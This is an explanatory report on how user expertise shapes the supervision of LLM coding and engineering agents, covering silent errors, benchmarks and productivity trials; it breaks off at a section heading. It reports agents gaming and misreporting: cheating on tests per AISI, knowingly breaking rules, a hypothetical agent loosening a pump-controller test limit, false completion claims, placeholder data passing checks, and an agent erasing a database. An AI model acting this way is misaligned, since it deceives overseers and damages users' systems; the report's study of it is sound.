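# Expertise and the safe supervision of LLM assistants in technical work

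## What does it mean to supervise an LLM assistant in technical work?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained on a very large body of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM assistant is a program built on such a model that answers questions or produces technical work on request, such as a beam calculation, a database query, a test plan or a few thousand lines of code. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known LLM assistants.

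A chatbot returns text, and nothing further happens until a person uses it, for example by copying code into a file or entering a number on a drawing. An agent is an LLM assistant that plans and carries out a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) excludes software that only completes the line a programmer is typing, because it neither plans nor acts. OpenAI advertises its GPT-6 Astra model for filling in online forms, analysing scientific data, installing and testing software, and troubleshooting problems on the screen. The same product can serve as both chatbot and agent, depending on what access the user gives it. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it does any damage, but an agent may run a bad command before anyone reads it.

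In a technical session with an agent, a person usually starts by typing an instruction, such as to find out why the monthly report counts refunds twice and fix it. The agent searches the files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error message, edits again and reports back. The person reads the agent's report, checks as much of the work as seems necessary, and types the next instruction. In an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that a typical session had about four such turns (*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, 2026). Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The agent also wrote about 2,400 words per turn, or nearly 10,000 over four turns. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution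 decisions (which files to change, which commands to run).

By December 2026 agents can finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still make mistakes. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at software tasks rated at roughly 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. Stronger models have followed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable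 results. But performance is very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

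### What "expert" can mean

Supervision is everything a person does to keep an assistant's work correct and safe: setting the task, setting limits, watching, checking and stepping in. The expertise a supervisor seems to need covers at least four things, and people often have one without the others.

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of a particular task, so it is much narrower than a job title. Anthropic gives the example of a senior engineer who is a beginner when asking a first question about the programming language Rust. In its contrasting example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python is the expert when she asks an agent for a Python script to reconcile accounts, which means matching two sets of records such as a ledger and a bank statement. She can tell the agent exactly which rules the script must enforce, and she catches the one case it mishandles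 at the end of the month.

But the task involves both accounts and software, and she is an expert only in accounts. She might well not notice if the script overwrote the original ledger each time it ran, or left the bank password in a file that anyone in the office could open. A programmer would probably spot both problems, but could read the same script for hours without seeing that a reconciliation rule was wrong.

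Tool experience is practice with a particular assistant, including a sense of where it tends to fail. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it almost always gets right. This knowledge presumably becomes outdated faster than the others. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its measured time horizon (the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time), so users who had learned how the older model behaved had some relearning to do.

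A supervisor also needs to know the particular site or codebase, such as which server the customers are using, why an odd-looking line from years ago has to stay, and which supplier's file always arrives late. Hardly any of this is in a textbook, and often nobody has written it down. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its test tasks are self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with existing code. A two-hour task on METR's scale is one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours; somebody who already knew the project might need much less. An agent starts a job knowing roughly as little about the project as the contractor does, so the supervisor has to supply the missing knowledge. The need for that knowledge probably explains part of the gap between a 12-hour result on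 METR's tasks and the poorer results on real work at OpenAI and Epoch.

Formal authority, finally, comes from seniority or a licence. It settles who may approve the work, and it gives a licensed engineer responsible charge, the duty to direct and control any work they sign or seal. It does not supply any of the knowledge. A head of department may not have written code for ten years, while the junior who looks after the database may know better than anyone what an agent must not touch but have no power to restrict the agent's access.

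### The five jobs of a supervisor

The supervisor specifies the task, sets limits, watches the assistant work, checks the result, and recovers when something goes wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues divide the work slightly differently, into control beforehand, joint planning, monitoring and review. Their evidence comes from interviews in the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the authors' own company. The interviews give a vivid picture of the work but can't establish how common any habit is, and the agents have improved a great deal since.

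Specifying the task means saying what to do and what will count as done. People mostly go wrong by leaving out what seems too obvious to mention. One of the developers compared it to planning a journey from X to Y with a break at T. Given only that, an agent will write a program with the stop at T built in, when the design needed a setting for how long to stop. People leave out requirements for security, speed and ease of maintenance in the same way. Newer models have not removed the problem. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested before, but it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. Specifying a task well requires domain expertise first, since people cannot ask for a safeguard they have never heard of, and then knowledge of the site. Tool experience helps them judge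 how much to spell out.

Before the agent starts, the supervisor decides which files it may change, which commands it may run, and when it must stop and ask. The usual controls are a deny list (actions the agent may never take), a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no harm), and approval prompts, in which the agent requests permission for a particular action. Setting these well takes tool experience, because a user has to know that the controls exist; one of the developers admitted to just using the default mode. But knowledge of the particular system matters more. Software agents have deleted files, and one from the company Replit erased a database. A supervisor who does not know which database is live, or whether a backup exists, cannot say what the agent should keep away from.

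Watching means following the work as it happens and stopping it if it goes off track. Experience with the tool matters most here, because the signs of trouble are often indirect. The developers noticed that a run was taking abnormally long, or that after half an hour to an hour the agent had begun doing things nobody had asked for. The watcher also needs subject knowledge to recognise a bad step rather than just a slow one. When a single instruction leads to a hundred actions, few people will follow every one, so in practice most will check only a sample.

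Checking an assistant's result means asking whether it is correct and whether it answers the right question. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A reviewer who only confirmed the arithmetic would have passed that work. For safety purposes, an expert review is a check by someone who could judge the work without the assistant's help, which requires domain expertise. A reviewer who has to ask the assistant whether its answer is correct may be doing something useful, but is not providing an independent check.

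Recovery is the job people think about least beforehand. The simplest case is an agent that has gone off course in the middle of a task. One developer found that correcting it on the spot did not work and that it was quicker to stop, rewrite the instruction and start again. Even successful tasks often need intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* cites OpenAI figures showing that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Recovery is harder when the agent has already done damage. The supervisor then needs to know what the agent changed, how to reverse it, and who else depends on the system, which is nearly all site knowledge. The supervisor may also need the authority to take the system out of service.

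### Silent errors and automation bias

A loud error stops the work or is obvious from the result, as when a program crashes or a calculation returns a negative mass. A silent error raises no warning and leaves a plausible, working result.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models and set their token budget, the cap on how much text each could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Anyone who has run such experiments would first suspect the set-up, but a reader without that experience would see nothing unusual in the finding.

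Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. This human weakness is understandable, because checking a tool that is usually right mostly turns up nothing. The assistant's tone does not help people spot its errors. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that about 10% of the agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong, and that it was just as confident in those. Asking the agent to explain itself is therefore not a sure remedy, and Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite research in which information from AI systems misled users and made the bias worse. Experts are susceptible too, since an engineer who could have found a mistake in a minute will miss it as a novice would if they don't look.

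### A successful result and a safe one

Success means that the person got what they set out to get. Safety means that neither the result nor anything the agent did along the way causes harm that the person would have wanted to prevent. Most available measurements are of success. Anthropic, for example, counts a session as a "verified success" when a model judges from the transcript that the user reached the goal and there is hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or code committed to the project. That is a reasonable measure of whether the session achieved its purpose, but the company says it cannot observe what happened in the real world afterwards, including whether anyone used the code.

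Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a script that deletes log files more than thirty days old. The agent writes it, runs it on a folder of sample files and confirms that it deletes only the old ones. But the script reads the folder's name from a setting, and if that setting is blank, it starts deleting from the top of the disk. The script passed every test but is still dangerous, because neither the engineer nor the agent thought to test a blank setting.

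Passing tests is weak evidence even of correctness. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite studies of agents' patches (small repairs to a program) that passed their tests but were functionally broken. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests alone. An agent can also cause harm while producing a good result, for example by sending customers' data to an outside company's servers while fixing a bug. Failure, however, is sometimes safe. If an agent stops with an error message and has changed nothing, the user loses only some time.

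How much supervision matters depends on where the work will be used. One developer was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Another, whose code went into a larger system that colleagues relied on, read and approved every line. The same log-cleaning script is harmless on an empty spare laptop, and the person who knows which machine it will run on may not be able to read the code.

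## Which mistakes do assistants make that only a knowledgeable reviewer would notice?

Someone has to know what the right result would look like to notice a silent error. Two 2026 studies counted silent errors in engineering simulations, where experts had already settled what a correct simulation should contain.

### Simulations that run and are still wrong

In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues asked 34 models to write programs that simulate mechanical systems, such as pendulums, a Newton's cradle and a four-wheeled car, from written descriptions. The researchers ran each program and an expert's version with the same masses and dimensions, then compared how the parts connect, how they move over time and what properties they have. For the simple and medium tasks, each model attempted each of 50 systems 20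 times, with different numbers each time.

Averaged over the eight best open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), 9.9% of tasks gave no working simulation, and another 17.1% gave one that ran to the end but failed at least one check. Of the 90.1% that ran, about 19% (17.1 ÷ 90.1) therefore failed a check. This slightly overstates how many were wrong, because a model also failed if it left a necessary component off a preliminary list, even if the simulation came out right. Wrong motion alone accounts for 12.6 of the 17.1 percentage points, or 14% of the simulations that ran.

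The table gives shares of all simple and medium tasks. The last column is part of the one before it.

| Models | Did not run | Ran but failed a check | Ran but moved wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 open-weight models (average) | 31.7% | 31.2% | 24.2% |
| Eight best open-weight models (average) | 9.9% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 12.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 3.6% |

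Better models made fewer errors of both kinds, but crashes declined much faster than errors in simulations that ran. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 86 of every 1,000 tasks, and only three of those failures were simulations that didn't run. A weak model's frequent crashes at least remind the user to be careful, but a simulation from Opus 4.8 that runs still has an 8.3% chance of being wrong, barely below the 8.6% for all its simulations. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may well make fewer errors, but the remaining errors will probably be even harder to spot.

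One of the harder tasks was to stand a table on the floor. The table's reference point was the centre of its top, so the program had to raise it by the height of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many models raised it only by the height of the legs, which put the feet slightly below the floor. In other tasks, models started a rolling wheel at the wrong speed or gave a body the wrong resistance to rotation, usually because they had picked the wrong shape for it. Anyone who knows mechanics can understand these mistakes at once when somebody points them out, but they are harder to find in a few hundred lines of code that runs normally.

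Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, studied agents that simulate the movement of atoms and sorted their errors into benign, loud and silent. Their example is the time step, the interval by which the simulation advances. Suppose the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Using 1 femtosecond is a benign error, which wastes computing time but does no harm. Using 10 is a loud error, because the simulation crashes. Using 3, which is only slightly too long, is a silent error and the most dangerous of the three, because the simulation runs to the end but gives corrupted results.

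One task was to measure how far lithium ions move through a battery fluid. Experts graded five randomly chosen scripts from the most basic version of the agent, which used the small model GPT-5-mini and could consult the software's manual. All five contained silent errors. An automated check of 100 such scripts passed only one, and the failed scripts all misused the same option. The instructions had asked the agent to stop the system as a whole from drifting, so it turned on an option called "com", for centre of mass. But in this command the option subtracts the average movement of the lithium ions alone, which is part of what the user wanted to measure. A reviewer who had never measured diffusion would probably miss the error, because the option's name matches the instruction and the result is plausible.

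Five scripts from a small model on one task cannot give a general error rate. The full system did much better. Of its 30 complete runs, 22 had no errors, four had benign errors, four had silent errors and none had loud errors. When a single GPT-5 agent did the whole job, 17 of 30 runs passed, one had a loud error and 12 had silent errors.

In four of the full system's runs, the data fell slightly short of the required quality and the agent should have extended the simulation. Instead, it reported a result each time. In three of the runs it warned that the data were inadequate and recommended a longer run, but in the other it gave no warning. Park and colleagues classed the three runs with warnings as benign and the other as silent, although the results were about equally unreliable in all four. An assistant that states its doubts can therefore reduce the expertise a user needs, but the user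 can't tell when it has left a doubt out.

### Which errors are most common, and which need an expert

Made-up formulas and material properties seem to be among the rarer problems in engineering calculations, although people often worry about them most. *EngChain* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tests models on engineering problems generated from templates with random numbers, so that they cannot simply recall the answers. An AI judge reviewed the steps in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions that did not match the reference, and accepted about three quarters of them as valid alternatives. Of the steps it considered errors, it attributed 59% to wrong concepts and only 14% to calculation.

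Human experts reached a different result in EngTrace, a later and larger version of the benchmark. Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four newer models. The majority blamed a calculation slip in 87 cases, a wrong formula or principle in 23, a wrong setup or assumption in 13, a wrong sign or direction in four, and invention in three. In the other seven they found no error. Wrong formulas, principles and setups thus outnumbered inventions by 12 to one, but calculation slips outnumbered all of these combined. The experts' verdict deserves more weight than the AI judge's, though the change of models may also explain part of the difference.

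Wrong formulas or principles made up 3% of the experts' diagnoses on easy problems and 28% on advanced ones. The share of calculation slips fell from 88% to 57%.

Conceptual errors, such as using a wrong formula, are rarer than calculation slips but matter more for supervision than their frequency suggests. Calculation slips are easy to miss when reading. But anyone can find them by putting the figures into a spreadsheet, whereas recalculating with a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer. When Gull and colleagues planted 60 conceptual errors in worked solutions, their automatic, rule-based checks of the numbers caught none, and AI judges missed most.

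Older evidence from design work puts even more weight on knowledge. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, set models 101 tasks such as designing a controller, a circuit or a load-bearing structure, and tested most designs by simulation or other task-specific software. No model passed more than 35% of the tasks. The researchers then sorted the failures of three models by hand into five main types:

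- missing domain knowledge
- breaking a stated constraint, such as a limit on cost or strength
- using a memorised textbook solution without adapting it to the task
- inventing equations, parameters or designs
- computing incorrectly

Missing knowledge and broken constraints together made up about 55–67% of the errors, and computation at most 9%. One failed design could count under several error types, so these shares are not directly comparable with EngTrace's. The pass rates are out of date, since every model in the study is at least a year and a half old. But the contrast between the two benchmarks probably reflects a difference between the tasks that hasn't changed. Textbook problems specify what to calculate and under what conditions, whereas a designer has to decide both.

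A good test can make some of these failures obvious. When Guo and colleagues gave the models their simulation results and let them try again, OpenAI's o3 passed almost 60% of a 71-task subset after ten rounds. But an expert had written those tests and knew which limits to include. If the supervisor forgets that a bracket will get hot, the simulation will run at room temperature and the bracket will pass.

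### A beam with the wrong ends

Suppose an engineer asks an assistant for the maximum bending moment in a steel floor beam. The beam spans 6 m and carries 10 kN on every metre of its length, its own weight included. The bending moment measures how strongly the load bends the beam at a given point, and the engineer needs the largest value to choose a size of beam. The request does not mention how the ends connect to the rest of the building. The assistant assumes fixed ends, meaning ends that cannot rotate, and uses the textbook formula for that case, where w is the load per metre and L the span:

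M = wL²/12 = 10 × 6² / 12 = 30 kNm

The arithmetic is correct, and so is the formula for a beam with fixed ends. But this beam will have simple connections, such as a light plate bolted to the upright part of the beam, and these let the ends rotate. The largest moment is then half as big again:

M = wL²/8 = 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kNm

The error is larger for the deflection, or sag, at the middle of the beam. The deflection is wL⁴/384EI with fixed ends and 5wL⁴/384EI with simple connections, where E is the stiffness of the steel and I depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. The real beam therefore sags five times as far as the assistant calculated. The last two rows of the table show both cases for an IPE 200, a common European steel beam 200 mm deep.

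| | Assumed: fixed ends | Real: simple connections |
|---|---|---|
| Force on each support | 30 kN | 30 kN |
| Moment at the ends | 30 kNm | 0 |
| Moment at the middle | 15 kNm | 45 kNm |
| Highest bending stress | 154 N/mm² | 232 N/mm² |
| Sag at the middle | 8 mm | 41 mm |

The assistant's figures make the IPE 200 beam look more than adequate, but its actual stress would come within 2% of the 235 N/mm² at which ordinary structural steel begins to yield. It would also sag 41 mm, while a common limit, the span divided by 360, allows about 17 mm. The floor would probably stay up under the expected load, but it would bounce, crack the plaster below, and have almost no safety margin for an overload.

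Structural software would not flag the mistake, because fixed ends are legitimate to model. If the engineer enters the beam with fixed ends, the program will also return 30 kNm, and a more detailed model with the same ends will return it more precisely. The usual sanity checks pass too, since the units are right and the two supports carry 30 kN each, which adds up to the full load of 60 kN. If the assistant writes a program for many such beams and tests it against wL²/12, every test will pass. A second assistant given the same incomplete description might make the same assumption.

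To object, a reviewer must know from the drawings that the connections are light bolted plates, and must know enough mechanics to see that such plates let the ends turn, which moves the largest moment from the ends to the middle. The site manager may know all about the connections but nothing about bending moments, while a structural engineer who has only the assistant's calculation can only ask what the ends are like. That question is still very useful, and the engineer is likely to ask it because wL²/8, one of the first formulas structural engineers learn, does not give 30.

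### Errors that are not honest slips

The assistant got the beam wrong because it lacked a fact and made a common assumption instead. Agents also produce misleading results by breaking the rules of a task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor labelled violations in the full record of each model's reasoning and actions, and AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a related problem in which agents solve a test task with information they were not meant to have and would not have in real use. Human reviewers confirmed each case of successful cheating that NIST reported.

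Some models break rules that they recognise. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in hacking exercises and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules, but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable.

In engineering work, cheating can look like success. For example, an agent writing a pump controller might find that one test keeps failing because the pressure overshoots its target by 12%, when the limit is 5%. The agent could then raise the limit in the test to 15% and report, truthfully, that all the tests pass. A reviewer who reads the changes will see the new limit, but only one who knows that the 5% limit was based on the strength of the pipes will realize that the change matters.

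A false excuse would be just as hard to judge. Suppose the agent leaves the test alone and reports that no controller could keep this pump's overshoot below 5%. The supervisor normally sees only that one attempt, so only someone who knows what a competent attempt should achieve can tell whether the report is true. A novice is more likely to conclude that the problem was hard.

### Where agents did better than people

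People also make silent errors. Gerstmayr and colleagues report that the best model in the mechanics benchmark found roughly as many human errors in the task descriptions and reference programs as it made itself on the simple and medium tasks. Agents can also write more reliable programs than people do in at least one respect.

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their documentation. The agents could not look at or run the originals. The researchers then fuzz tested both sets, feeding each program huge amounts of random or slightly altered input to see whether it crashed or hung. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written versions and five in the agents' versions. Three of the five failures in the agents' versions came from existing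 libraries that the human-written programs also use.

Many of the human failures were classic programming mistakes, such as reading past the end of a table in memory. In the text viewer "less", the agents avoided three such crashes by organising the data differently. But their version of "ptx", which builds an index of words, used a method so slow that it took over ten minutes to process a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks.

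This is good evidence for carefully supervised agents, but we can infer little from it about careless use. The agents worked through five stages with checklists, tests and repeated audits, and a human operator settled questions that the manuals left open. They also had a detailed description of a finished program, which most projects lack. Shafique and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which agents added features to existing software, and the best agent produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time.

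Fuzz testing also registers only crashes and hangs, so a program that quickly and reliably gives wrong answers will pass. For example, a program that wrongly treated every beam as having fixed ends could run on random input for months without failing the test.

The Linux programs had silent errors of this kind while the agents were building them. In "less", the program accepted and stored eleven options but never used them. The fault remained after four rounds of AI audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests only checked that the program accepted an option. Agents also declared partly written features complete, and claimed permission to skip others when nobody had given it.

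The worst case was "make", a tool that assembles large programs from their source code. The agents' version passed all the tests they had written for it and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered this because they knew what people use "make" for and tried it on real software, including the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. They then needed about another week to repair it.

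Sometimes the agents' version avoided a crash by doing less. The human-written "tnftp", a file transfer program, crashed on certain characters because of a fault in a library. The agents' version never reached the faulty code because it handled only plain unaccented characters and silently dropped any others typed at its prompt. This counts as an improvement in fuzz testing, but a user who typed "účet.pdf" would probably request "et.pdf" from the server instead.

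## Do users with more expertise get better and safer results?

People who know the subject of a task get better results from agents, and a working knowledge is enough to get most of that advantage. There is much less evidence that their results are also safer, because most studies measure success or speed.

### 400,000 sessions with a coding agent

The largest study is Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, which came from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. No researcher read individual transcripts. Instead, the company had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each one and rate the user's expertise in that particular task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model looked for three signals:

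- how precisely the user framed the instructions
- what the user asked the agent to verify
- whether the user tended to correct the agent, or the agent the user

The model also judged whether each session was a verified success. Passing tests, committed code, and the user's explicit confirmation all counted as hard evidence.

Experts might choose different tasks from novices, so Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work on the same subject. The sessions also had to have a similar estimated value (roughly what a freelancer would charge for the job) and come from the same broad group of users, either those with software jobs or those without.

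In the table, a troubled session is one with firm evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. An abandoned session is a troubled one that failed without the agent writing any code.

| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
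| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

The rows on troubled sessions may understate the value of expertise. Experts ran into trouble less often, and their troubled sessions were worth, on average, about twice as much as novices', so they were probably stuck on harder problems. Anthropic controlled for this only roughly.

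Occupation mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions and everyone else in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, the ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic notes that managers may just be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they asked for.

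Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of that gap comes from differences in the tasks. With those held constant, each step up the expertise scale brought 9% more actions and 13% more text, or about 40% and 60% over four steps. This is good for productivity, but it also gives experts more work to check after every instruction.

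### Why a working knowledge is nearly enough

Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels of expertise. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject is enough to steer the agent, and that deep specialisation adds only a little.

If a monthly report counts refunds twice, a novice might tell the agent only that the numbers look wrong. Someone with a working knowledge would say that refunds appear twice in the March total and that the total should match the ledger, which tells the agent what to fix and how to check it. An expert might add that a refund paid in April for a March sale belongs in April. The agent could probably finish the job without that detail. The tests would pass, the user would commit the code, and the session would count as a verified success, but the report could still be wrong at the end of every month.

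The levelling off is partly due to how success is measured. Intermediate users already reach at least partial success 91% of the time, which leaves little room for experts to do better. And a silent error lowers the score only if somebody notices it during the session. If experts' main advantage over competent users is preventing or catching such errors, that advantage would largely not show up in this study's results.

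### How far to trust the ratings

The same model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so its expertise ratings may partly reflect how smoothly the session went. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can share a bias, and the company admits that the ratings are hard to validate.

The signals for expertise also mix what people know with what they do. A user who catches the agent's mistake earns a higher rating, and the correction also makes success more likely. An expert who approves everything without reading it would probably get a lower rating. The study is therefore decent evidence that informed, active steering works, but it doesn't show how much knowledge helps a person who isn't paying attention.

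Verified success also depends on users' habits. Novices may be less likely to run tests or commit their code, so they may leave less hard evidence even when they get what they wanted. The looser measure is less affected by this problem and still shows a large gap, with 23% of novice sessions failing to reach even partial success, compared with 8–9% for intermediate users and above. The way the model rated people is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

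### Putting an expert's knowledge into the prompt

Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid the rating problem by giving agents the same tasks with different amounts of human knowledge. Nobody watched or corrected the agents afterwards, so these experiments cover only one of the supervisor's jobs, specifying the task.

In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated different users by changing the prompt. In an interactive proof, a prover has to convince a checking program that a claim is true. For example, the claim might be that two networks of points and lines differ in structure, not just in their labels. The program secretly picks one of the networks and scrambles its labels, and the prover must identify which one it was. A good enough prover can always do this if the networks differ, but if they are the same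 it can only guess, and over many rounds it will almost certainly guess wrong at least once.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra attempted 40 multi-round tasks of this general kind under each of four prompts.

| Simulated user | What the prompt added | Tasks passed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 9 |
| Engineer | Practical advice, such as recording the checker's messages and leaving time for the final submission | 14 |
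| Student | The general approach to this type of problem | 9 |
| Expert | The construction of this particular problem and a strategy for solving it | 22 |

The student prompt improved the agent's choice of method. The number of runs with a fundamentally inadequate method fell from 24 to 18, but the number in which the agent chose a broadly correct method and failed to carry it out rose from 7 to 13. The engineer prompt contained no subject knowledge, yet the agent completed five more tasks with it, mainly because it prevented slips in the procedure.

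The expert's score of 22 is too large a jump to be chance, since the baseline score barely changed when Shu and colleagues repeated it. But the expert prompt revealed how the researchers had built each problem, which a real expert would often have to work out. The study also used only one model for this comparison. And because a program checks every proof, a wrong answer is nearly always a loud error, so the results do not show whether experts catch silent ones.

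In *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave six models eight building-engineering jobs that engineers had already completed, such as calibrating a model of how a building heats and cools, or predicting when people will be in the building. Each engineer first wrote a request as if to a colleague. An AI reviewer then questioned the engineer until the goal, the data, the required files and the scoring were all clear, and turned the answers into a structured request. Finally, the engineer could add advice, such as a recommended procedure, common mistakes or useful software.

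The structured request raised the average score from 27 to 75 out of 100, and the success rate from 5% to 76%. In a separate set of matched runs, adding the engineers' advice lowered the average score from 77 to 74 and the success rate from 79% to 68%. The change in score ranged from a loss of 12 points for one model to a gain of three for another.

The structured requests already contained a lot of expertise. To produce the eight requests, the AI reviewer asked the engineers 361 questions, for instance about which data to use and what would count as a pass. Only the advice on method came later. The agents needed an expert to tell them what was required far more than they needed expert advice on how to do it.

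The engineer's workflow sometimes held the assistant back. When modeling a heat pump, the assistant followed the workflow step by step in 15 of the 18 runs where it was provided, and got exactly the engineer's score, 94.4. In 11 other runs, most of them without the workflow, the assistant checked the errors at each outdoor temperature and found that the pump behaved differently in cold weather, which the engineer had missed. Those runs scored at least 99.5.

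Taken with the proof tasks, this suggests that advice on method helps an agent that has no good method of its own but hinders one that would have found a better method. The supervisor can't always know in advance which case applies, and it may change with the next model.

The increase from 27 to 75 probably exaggerates how bad the first attempts were. An AI grader attributed 101 of the 120 failures on the original requests to unclear requirements, and in most of those the agent had done reasonable work in the wrong form. On one task, all nine runs by Claude models collected the correct weather data but failed because they left out coordinate columns, which the request had not mentioned and a colleague would have added in a minute.

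Still, people with experience of agents wrote incomplete requests. Seven of the eight jobs came from self-described agent builders, but none of the eight original requests was complete. Clarifying each one took a median of 16 rounds of questions and 65 minutes of the engineer's time. Some of that effort went into defining scoring rules in more detail than an ordinary request would need.

A clear request doesn't guarantee a safe result either. In nine runs, agents that could not reach the weather service filled the required files with placeholder values, which passed the format checks and earned half marks. Someone who knew the local climate might have spotted the placeholders quickly, but only if they opened the files.

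### Do experts know how much they gain?

Experts can be badly wrong about how much an assistant helps them. The standard example is a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, when the tools were far weaker than they are now (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 real tasks that they supplied. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

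The 19% figure is weak evidence about current agents, but the participants' misjudgement of AI's effect is still informative. They were not bad at estimating in general, since their forecasts of how long each task would take matched the actual times fairly well. But to judge the effect of AI, they also needed to know how long the same task would have taken without it, which nobody can observe. Outside experts in economics and machine learning did even worse, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

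The programmers' knowledge seems to have limited how much AI could help them. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best, although Becker and colleagues warn against relying on such small subsets. Someone who already knows which line to change can often change it faster than explain it. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The finished work was of similar quality with and without AI. That is a fairly good result for safety, though these projects have strict standards and other people usually review the code.

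METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the raw estimates in February and explained why it did not trust them. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals ran from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown.

The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. More programmers refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that stood to gain the most from AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred others, and programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long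 any one task had taken.

METR thinks programmers were likely getting more speed from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the gain. The refusals are not good evidence of a large gain either. They show that programmers like the tools, but the programmers in the first trial also thought, mistakenly, that AI was saving them time.

Asking people directly has the same weakness. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for the value AI added to their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

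If experts can misjudge something as easy to measure as time, they may be no better at judging how many errors they catch. They get even less feedback on errors, since a missed one may not show up for months. Supervisors' confidence in their own checking is therefore weak evidence that the work is safe.

### Does expertise make code more secure?

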